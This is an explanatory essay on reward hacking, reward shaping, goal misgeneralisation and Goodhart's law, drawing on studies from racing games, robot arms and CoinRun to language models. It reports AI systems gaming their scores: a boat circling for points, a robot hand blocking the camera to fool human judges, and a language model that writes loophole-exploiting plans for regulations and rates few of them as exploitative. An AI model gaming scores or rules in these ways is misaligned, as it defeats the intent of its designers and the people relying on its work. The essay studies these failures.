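OpenAI welcomed surfing because it wanted to know whether competition would keep producing new strategies, but a robot trained this way to search a real building would have learned a move that doesn't work on real floors. Having an opponent made the discovery more likely, because once the hiders had a good shelter, a seeker could gain from any flaw in the physics that got it inside.

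Programs can also find such flaws without an opponent, as in digital evolution, which improves designs by the same kind of variation and selection as AlphaEvolve. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) presents stories of unexpected results from researchers in the field, selected from 90 submissions, and notes that evolution sometimes exposes hidden bugs in the code. Because the stories were chosen for being surprising, the collection shows that this happens in many laboratories but not how often.

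### Racing and unwritten rules

Gran Turismo, Sony's series of racing video games, simulates driving realistically, and a car alone on the track has an obvious goal, a fast lap. But a program gets a lap time only once per lap, which is too rarely to teach it when to brake for a particular corner. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored the car's progress along the course instead. This is a good proxy because a car that gets further round the track in the same time is on its way to a faster lap. Their program beat the fastest driver in a set of more than 50,000 human players.

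Racing against other cars makes the goal harder to express as a score. A driver is supposed to win without shoving rivals off the road, and people judge this partly by feel. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) gives the task as "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". For Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing program, game designers and reinforcement learning specialists worked out over time how to turn that aim into numbers.

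A made-up example shows why this takes tuning. Suppose passing a rival earns 10 points, and the program can either barge past, which always causes a collision, or attempt a clean pass, which causes one 10% of the time. If the penalty for a collision is 5 points, barging earns a net 5, so the program will barge when it has no room for a clean pass. If the penalty is 200 points, even a clean attempt loses 10 on average, so the program will stay behind its rival for the whole race. Only a penalty between 10 and 100 points makes the program attempt clean passes but not barge. That range changes with the collision risk, which differs from corner to corner.

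*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a later program that drives from camera images. The researchers considered only trained versions that spent less time in contact with other cars than a human champion had in his worst result, then picked the one with the largest winning margin. As with the video targets, the limit comes first, so nobody has to decide how many seconds of lead a collision is worth. Time in contact is still a proxy for sportsmanship, since it doesn't record who caused the collision.

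Sony's researchers have also tried using a language model for the tuning. In each of four rounds, the model reads the one-sentence task description and writes ten candidate scoring rules. A filter keeps five, and the researchers train a driver on each. A person still judges whether the racing is fair and gives feedback on the driving between rounds.

### Rules written for people

Regulations already resemble games, because they set out permitted actions, thresholds and penalties, but their wording usually captures only part of their purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) turned 72 regulatory settings into scored games to see whether a language model trained to score well would find the gaps between wording and purpose.

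Thirty-two of the games use real rules, in areas such as finance and health care, with loopholes that authorities later closed. The researchers restored the original rules and kept the later fixes as an answer key. They planted the loopholes in another 20 games. The last 20 retell those 20 games in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that knowledge of real institutions would help less.

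The model in training is given the rules and a list of what earns and loses points. In a game about social media, 1,000 views earn 1 point, a removed post loses 10 and a suspended account loses 100. It is told to write a high-scoring strategy, with no mention of loopholes, and it writes a plan in ordinary language. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, determines which actions on a fixed list the plan involves, their consequences and the resulting score. The model in training is never shown the list of actions or the rules for determining their consequences.

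The training reward resembles Ranked Reward. A plan that breaks a rule earns 0. Any other plan earns 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 for its rank among the six plans written in that round. After each round, Gemini writes a new rule to close every loophole that worked, and the next round's instructions include it. Ten rounds give 60 plans per game.

In one game, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on a flight and 50 points for arriving. A ticket from A to C that changes planes at B sometimes costs less than a ticket from A to B, so some passengers buy the ticket to C and leave the airport at B. The model's plan used this trick and included advice to carry only hand luggage, because checked bags would go on to C. Airlines have adopted ten rule changes against such practices, and the plan conflicted with nine of them.

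Liu and colleagues measured the share of known fixes that matched at least one of a method's plans. They compared training against three methods that used the same number of plans but left the model unchanged.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| 60 plans written independently | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules added | 43% | 46% | 51% |
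| Combining and mutating the best plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

The 61% figure, the study's main result, therefore covers only the 32 real settings. The untrained model found 54% of the same fixes in 60 independent attempts, so most of the ability was there before training. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one. Training made the plans more accurate on the real rules. There, 91% of the trained model's plans matched a known fix, compared with 84% of the untrained model's independent plans. Training also seemed to teach something general. The best version trained only on the real rules beat models trained directly on the other two sets by more than 15 percentage points, although picking the best of several versions inflates that result.

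The model's usual safeguards made little difference. It often refused when the researchers asked it outright to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never when they asked for a high score, though the plans exploited the same kinds of gap. When asked to review the loopholes it had found, it identified only 37% as exploitative. Making the games' penalties 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the total number it found.

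In five games that ran for 100 rounds, closing loopholes one at a time didn't stop the model from finding new ones either. The new rules often banned a particular plan without closing the gap it exploited, so many of the model's later plans obeyed the wording of the rules but relied on the same trick.

Gemini scored the plans in a simulation, so a model that had only learned to write plans Gemini scored highly could look as though it had learned to get around the rules. Liu and colleagues checked for this. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of Gemini's judgments about which actions a plan involved, and agreed with 93 of 100 of its decisions about whether a plan matched a known fix. The trained model also couldn't reliably predict which of two plans Gemini would score higher. No plan was tested on a real airline or regulator, so the researchers present the results as evidence that this kind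 of training can lead to loophole-seeking, not as an estimate of real economic damage.

In a game based on the American law on generic drugs, the fixes for the first loopholes the model found followed the order of real reforms. The first matched a 2003 change that stopped drug companies from repeatedly delaying a cheaper rival. The next matched a 2013 court ruling on payments to rivals for staying off the market, and later ones matched bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could run such games on draft rules before they take effect, with experts checking each loophole before anyone acts on it.

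## Writing the score: hints, stand-ins and the behaviour they produce

Sony's researchers scored progress along the racetrack because a lap time arrives too rarely to learn from. In many tasks the problem is worse, because a program that moves at random may never finish. Suppose a task takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four choices each time. A program choosing at random would succeed about once in a trillion attempts, and every failed attempt would score zero, however close it came.

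Designers therefore often add points for partial progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, show how much it can matter. Their simulated robot arm has 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When the program earned points only for a finished stack, it made no progress. The researchers then added smaller rewards for the stages before it:

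- With points for grasping the brick, the program learned to grasp, but very slowly.
- With points for reaching the brick as well, it learned to grasp much sooner but got no further.
- With points that also rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick, and as the held brick neared its place on the stack, it learned the whole task.

These extra points caused new problems. One version of the program picked up the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would end its grasping points before the stacking points began. Another learned a grip that didn't work for stacking.

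Popov and colleagues also trained a program without the extra points. They started each play at some point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller, so the finish was sometimes only a few moves away. The program then learned the task from the finishing score alone, with the equivalent of less than an hour's practice on 16 robots. But this method only works if a person or program can already do the task.

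### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they gave points for riding towards the goal and took none away for riding away from it. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned points on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

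Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four squares with the goal at the end. Each step loses 1 point, except that the step into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight to the goal returns −3 + 100 = 97. Adding a hint of 3 points for each of the three steps towards the last square raises this to 106, but a step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the rider can repeat them. Fifty such detours before finishing bring the return to 156. Each extra detour adds another point, so the best policy is to keep going back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

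The fix is to take back the 3 points whenever the bicycle moves backward. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back loses 4, so the two steps together lose 2 points, as they did before anyone added hints.

### Hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this repair. The designer gives every position s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for positions that look closer to success. When the program moves from s to s′, it receives the extra points

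F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. In the row of squares, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well, and γ is 1.

Consider a play of three steps that passes through positions s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The extra points count for less at each later step, like all the others:

- Step 1 adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- Step 2 adds γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)], which is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- Step 3 adds γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)], which is γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

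In the total, γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the program took.

If the designer sets the potential of the end position to 0, the first term disappears. It also disappears in a game that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, because γⁿ shrinks towards 0. Either way,

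new return = old return − Φ(s₀)

Every policy starts from the same position, so every return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. If the moves involve chance, the points still cancel along each possible path, and therefore on average too.

Under this rule, Popov's robot arm would earn its grasping points once, when it lifted the brick, and lose them if it dropped it. Holding the brick for longer would earn nothing more.

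Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added points can make an inferior policy score highest in some environment, so a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing how the environment behaves has to use potentials. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to cases where the designer knows certain things about the environment.

The best possible potential is the value of each position under the best policy. With that potential, the best move in any position has an expected score of 0 and every worse move has one below 0, so the program could find the best move by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows those values before training, but a rough estimate can help. Ng and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where each step scores −1 and a move goes the intended way at least 80% of the time. They set each square's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a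 square 8 steps away has a potential of −10. A bad estimate can slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

The theorem guarantees that the hints preserve the main score's ranking, but that ranking may itself be wrong. If the main score rewards the wrong thing, perfectly designed hints will make the program learn the wrong thing faster.

### A boat that didn't finish the race

The best-known example of a wrong main score comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points directly for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced and included the game in an internal set of tests.

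The trained program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

Some invented numbers show how a loop can beat a finish. With a discount rate of 0.99, a prize of 100 points for finishing, 50 steps away, is worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5. A loop that yields 10 points every 5 steps for ever is worth

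10 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + …) = 10 × 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 194

Circling is the program's best strategy under this score. Racing would be better only if the finishing prize exceeded about 320 points. Changing the discount rate wouldn't help, because with these numbers the loop is worth at least two and a half times as much as the finish at every rate.

Potential-based hints wouldn't help. If the designer based the potential on the distance to the finishing line, with a starting value of −30, both returns would rise by 30, to 90.5 and 224, so the boat would still circle.

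Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, which reasonably explains why a game designer might put them along the route. But OpenAI trained the program on the game's own score. The targets were the main score, so there was no separate, correct score to which the theorem could apply.

### A flipped block and a hovering claw

One measurement can be enough to make the score differ from the goal. Popov's robot arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead of picking it up, because the score was based on the height of the brick's underside, and flipping the brick raises that face.

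A score based on human judgments can have gaps too. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people chose which of two short video clips came closer to the goal, and the program learned from their choices. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping because the judges couldn't tell from a flat picture how far away the hand was. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge.

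### A taste for goblins

A faulty score can also encourage one small habit, and in a language model the effects can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't especially alarm the company, but mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4.

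ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. OpenAI had trained one of these, "Nerdy", with a score that rewarded playful, enthusiastic writing. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy score tended to be higher for answers with the words. The creatures happened to appear in the kind of writing that the score favoured, and training made them more frequent, though no one had meant to reward them.

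OpenAI gave these points only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but goblins became more common without it too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit carried over from the Nerdy training. It adds that later training can strengthen such a habit, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for it to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

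OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the score that favoured goblins and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI told the model not to mention creatures. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction in Codex, which makes an exception only if they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

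The goblins did little harm and were easy to notice because anyone can recognise the word. If a score slightly favoured overconfident answers, overconfidence could spread in the same way, but users would have no single odd word to complain about.

### People find the gaps too

The same thing happens when humans play for points. In Foldit, a free online game, players fold a virtual protein and, in some puzzles, also choose its amino acids. *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues, 2019) describes how players compete to build the model with the lowest energy, as calculated by the research software Rosetta. Low energy gives a high score because a real protein chain tends to settle into its lowest-energy shape.

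The score is a proxy, however. A design works only if its intended shape has lower energy than every other shape the chain could take, and nobody can check them all. The energy formula is also an approximation. Foldit staff member bkoep writes in the post *The Foldit protein design paper* that energy alone was not enough, and the team had to adjust the score and add rules, including one about whether a design has a proper core. At every stage, the team relied on players' work to expose the problems, because players are very good at exploring shapes unlike anything in nature, where the formula may have unexpected weaknesses.

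Players also search differently from automatic design programs, which accept only small temporary penalties. Players routinely accept large ones that lead to a better score later, much as Strassen's first moves make the table look worse. This probably helps them find good designs, and it may also help them find flaws in the score.

The team could tell good designs from flawed ones because it had a laboratory. *Recent advances in de novo protein design* reports that players produced more than ten million designs, and that Foldit's developers made and tested 146 of the best. Of these, 56 folded into stable, separate proteins, so most of the chosen designs failed even after the revisions. The researchers worked out the structures of four successful designs in detail, and all four closely matched the players' models. One player asked whether a protein that folded correctly but formed neat pairs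 could count as a success. A staff member replied that a design succeeds only if it behaves as its designer intended, and that most of the failures in that test had simply clumped together.

Researchers are still correcting the energy formula. *Using experimental results of protein design to guide biomolecular energy-function development* examined designs that Rosetta had rated as stable but that were unstable in the laboratory. One cause was that Rosetta let atoms crowd too closely in the protein's core. The researchers adjusted a few of the formula's numbers, which largely removed the crowding when they used Rosetta to refine known protein structures.

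### A correct score and the wrong lesson

Better scoring can't solve every problem of this kind, because a program can learn the wrong aim from a score that is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores. Software generates many different levels, so the program can't succeed by memorising a few.

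In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the program learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had always earned the same points as getting the coin.

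This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Unlike in reward hacking, the score falls when the program does the wrong thing. The CoinRun program scored poorly on the new levels under the same rule used in training, whereas the CoastRunners boat scored very well while doing something its designers didn't want. The training results would not have revealed the problem, because even a separate record of coins collected would have looked perfect.

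The test score can also be misleading, because a character running right will often bump into the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) trained a program on 100,000 levels and found that it got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline program, used to show how often a player gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The trained program did not seek out the coin and carried on past it, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

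Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the program was heading right or for the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and the program ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the program that estimates how good each position is gave its highest values just before the wall, with no noticeable difference when a coin was visible. Although the score correctly rewarded reaching the coin, the policy had learned to move right and the value estimate had learned to favour positions near the wall.

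To distinguish a wrong aim from incompetence, the researchers tested whether a program's moves on a small grid were better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed routine without one. When a program kept walking to the place where the goal used to be, the calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was over 99.9%. The probability was 7% for a program that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The distinction matters because a competent program with the wrong aim can do more damage than one that gets stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, where researchers have to judge from behaviour.

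A program can also learn to pursue something that is only a useful step towards the intended goal. In another game, the program earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When the researchers changed the game to have twice as many keys as chests, the program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

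Sometimes a training score is consistent with more than one aim. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about shape or colour, which the training score did not distinguish.

The remedy is to include cases in training where the possible aims earn different scores. The original CoinRun levels varied a lot in everything except the coin's position, and putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to find it anywhere. A maze game, in which the program had to find a piece of cheese in the top right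 corner, needed more variety. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a small area around that corner during training, the program still tended to head for the corner, and it stopped doing so only once the area was quite large.

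## Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap between score and goal

Exploiting a bad score takes some skill. In CoastRunners, a program steering the boat at random would not have learned to score by circling the lagoon. A better program should therefore find more loopholes, and training that raises its score could make it worse at the task. Researchers have proved theorems about when this can happen and run experiments to see how often it does. They usually represent the intended goal as a second score, the *true score*, which they do not use to train the program.

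### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

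- *Regressional*: the measure is inexact, so picking the highest scorers partly means picking the luckiest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: the measure follows the goal over its usual range but not at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Foldit's players ran into a similar problem when they explored protein shapes unlike any in nature.
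- *Causal*: someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' marks doesn't teach them anything.
- *Adversarial*: people with goals of their own respond to the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

Regressional failure is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but it is also the mildest kind. Suppose an employer tests job applicants. Their ability averages 50 with a variance of 100, and luck adds or subtracts an amount that averages 0 and also has a variance of 100. If both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), then

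expected ability = 50 + (mark − 50) × 100/(100 + 100)

An applicant with a mark of 70 has an expected ability of 60, and one with 90 has an expected ability of 70. The top scorers will, on average, be less able than their marks suggest, but hiring them is still the employer's best choice.

The effect of stronger optimisation depends on how errors in the measure are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies measures that equal the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, the harm is slight. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

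Rare clerical mistakes can have a similar effect in the hiring example. Suppose a mistake adds 100 marks to one test in 1,000. Almost every mark above 130 is then the result of a mistake. If the employer raises the pass mark from 90 to 130, the average ability of those who pass falls from about 65 to about 51.

### Scores that can reverse a ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy score could do any harm at all. They call a proxy score and a true score *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ for which

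J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score and lowers the true one.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A score that counts the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It gives equal scores to some results that the owner values differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

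Randomised policies remove that safety. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, averages 0.5 points on both scores. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true score, so it does worse than the first robot on the proxy but better on the true score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true score, or if one of the two scores is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

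A map helps to explain how a change of policy can raise the proxy score but lower the true score. Each policy is a point, placed according to how often it makes each move in each position, and each score rises steadily in one direction. If the true score rises to the north and the proxy to the north-east, a step east-south-east raises the proxy and lowers the true score. Randomised policies fill an area of the map, so such a step is always possible from some of them. Limiting the program to policies with nearly the highest possible proxy score doesn't prevent this, because those policies fill an area too.

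A finite set of policies is a set of separate points, and there may be no point in the harmful direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set allows at least one proxy that is safe but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the points do not all lie on one line.

The theorem proves that a harmful switch exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts policies that a program is very unlikely to discover, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change. A hackable score can even have the right best policy. If a score gives 1 point for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, cleaning only the kitchen scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, but a robot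 with time to clean all three still scores highest by doing so.

### Scores that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a program pursues an incomplete score as far as it can. It describes the world with a list of attributes that people want more of. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and the score includes only some of them.

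They first prove that if the program's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If any amount of such an attribute remained, the program could trade it for more of an attribute that the score counts.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, variety and the community's well-being, but they score only revenue and interactions, which are easier to measure. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. No quantity can fall below 0. Suppose revenue and interactions start at 1 unit each, variety and well-being start at 7 each, and the two quantities in each pair stay equal.

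| Revenue and interactions (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves throughout, while the true score rises to its best possible value and then falls below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the true score eventually falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the designer includes. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each extra unit of something is worth less than the last. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

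Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are too weak, because they don't guarantee harm when omitted attributes can fall only a little, and too strong, because they rule out any true score with a limit on how bad things can get.

In Neth's example, limited resources constrain two quantities, happiness and beauty, so that 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. A program that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25. Maximising the same flawed score can therefore make things better or worse, depending on the starting point.

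Neth proposes a different condition for harm. Suppose the world now has more than the minimum of some attribute the proxy omits, and every possible state with only the minimum would be worse than the present. Optimising the proxy fully then leaves things worse than doing nothing. This condition seems plausible for many things people care about, but it doesn't determine how long the gains last before that point.

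### Treating a means as an end

A score can also fail by rewarding a useful step as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how severe this can be, using a game with three positions. The program waits in a position worth nothing until it gets a chance to move to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point. From there it can move to the goal, which is worth many points, and then it returns to waiting.

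Suppose the wait averages 98 steps and the goal is worth 100 points. A round trip takes 100 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.99 a step. Now suppose the proxy gives 2 points for each step on the stepping stone instead of subtracting 1. A round trip then earns 1.02 proxy points a step, but staying on the stepping stone forever earns 2. The best policy under the proxy therefore never reaches the goal, and its true score is −1 a step, the worst possible.

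Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward causes this if the goal is worth enough and the wait is long enough. Potential-based hints avoid this problem because a program gains nothing more from them by staying on the stepping stone.

The same confusion can arise when a program learns its score from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste or may be thinking of their health. Standard methods treat such choices as evidence about immediate reward. If people are instead considering where each option leads, the learned score can end up measuring the value of positions rather than their reward.

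This appears to have happened in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on a learned score climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the score was high for positions that people saw as progress. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a stepping stone is easy to, but they have proved the severe result only for their three-position game.

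### Sudden drops

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested whether more capable programs do more damage with a bad score. Its four environments involved controlling self-driving cars in simulated traffic, setting restrictions in a pandemic, managing diabetic patients' blood sugar and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxy scores, with three types of mistake:

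- *Misweighting*: the score includes the right quantities but gives one too much or too little weight, such as too small a penalty for sharp acceleration.
- *Ontological*: the score uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of average journey time.
- *Scope*: the score measures the right thing in too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a junction.

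The researchers made the programs more capable by enlarging their networks, training them for longer, or giving them finer control over their moves or a less noisy view of the position. With five of the nine proxies, more capable programs earned higher proxy scores and lower true scores. In four of those five cases, the true score dropped suddenly once the program passed some level of capability.

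In one traffic test, a self-driving car has to join a motorway full of human-driven cars, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Programs with small networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks learned to stop on the slip road. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway, and all eleven drive at 50 miles an hour if the self-driving car merges. If it stops, the other ten can drive at 60, and the average rises to about 55 even though one car isn't moving. The stopped car never finishes its journey, so the average journey time gets much worse.

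Sudden drops make it hard to judge safety by testing weaker programs. The other four proxies were also flawed but did not cause this problem. The researchers chose the environments and the mistakes themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often bad scores cause harm elsewhere.

### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Some of these failures occurred even though the proxy and true scores were positively correlated. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this fact. It starts from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and counts a score as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true score over the situations and moves the policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a program trained on such a proxy gets a lower true score than the base policy.

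The car on the slip road fits this definition because it does worse than ordinary human drivers. Unlike the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this one does not count a proxy as hackable just because the proxy reverses the ranking of one obscure pair of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as the less strict of the two.

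Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds usually go with shorter journeys. But people rarely park on slip roads, so data on ordinary driving contains almost no evidence about whether this holds when someone does.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a strong correlation can mislead. A language model gives one of three answers to a question.

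| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between true quality and the proxy score is 0.88 because it depends almost entirely on A and B, but C has the highest proxy score and the lowest quality.

Suppose the model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With one answer, the average quality is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because the selection usually replaces B with A. With 20, it falls to 0.73, because C is quite likely to be among the answers. With 100, it falls to 0.47.

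### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train such models against a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. Human judges would have been too expensive for the study, so the researchers replaced them with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then trained language models on the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to measure the true score.

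In reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two models differ in the answers they are likely to give. The number α determines how much training raises R at first, and β determines how strongly it later lowers R. R is measured relative to the starting model, which scores 0.

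Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, which is zero when ln d = 1. The true score therefore peaks at d ≈ 2.72, where it is 2.72 × (1 − 0.5), or 1.36. It falls back to zero when ln d = 2, at d ≈ 7.39, and after that the trained model is worse than the one it started from. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so the peak in the true score can't be detected from the proxy score alone.

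Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α stayed about the same. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β lets optimisation go further before the true score starts to fall. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about d = 2.72 to about d = 20.1 and raises the best true score from 1.36 to about 5.

Gao and colleagues also tested writing n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, where the curve is d(α − βd). They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The predictions matched well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

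They suggest that noise in the reward model accounts for part of the α term, and that extremal failure mostly accounts for the β term. Noise like that in the hiring example can make the gains smaller than the proxy suggests, but it can't make the true score fall. Their example of extremal failure is a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better. Training against it eventually produces answers longer than anyone wants, which the team had seen in other experiments.

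The natural remedy is to stop training near the peak. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments the penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that model. The peak is hard to locate because its position depends on β, which a developer can't measure without some access to the true score.

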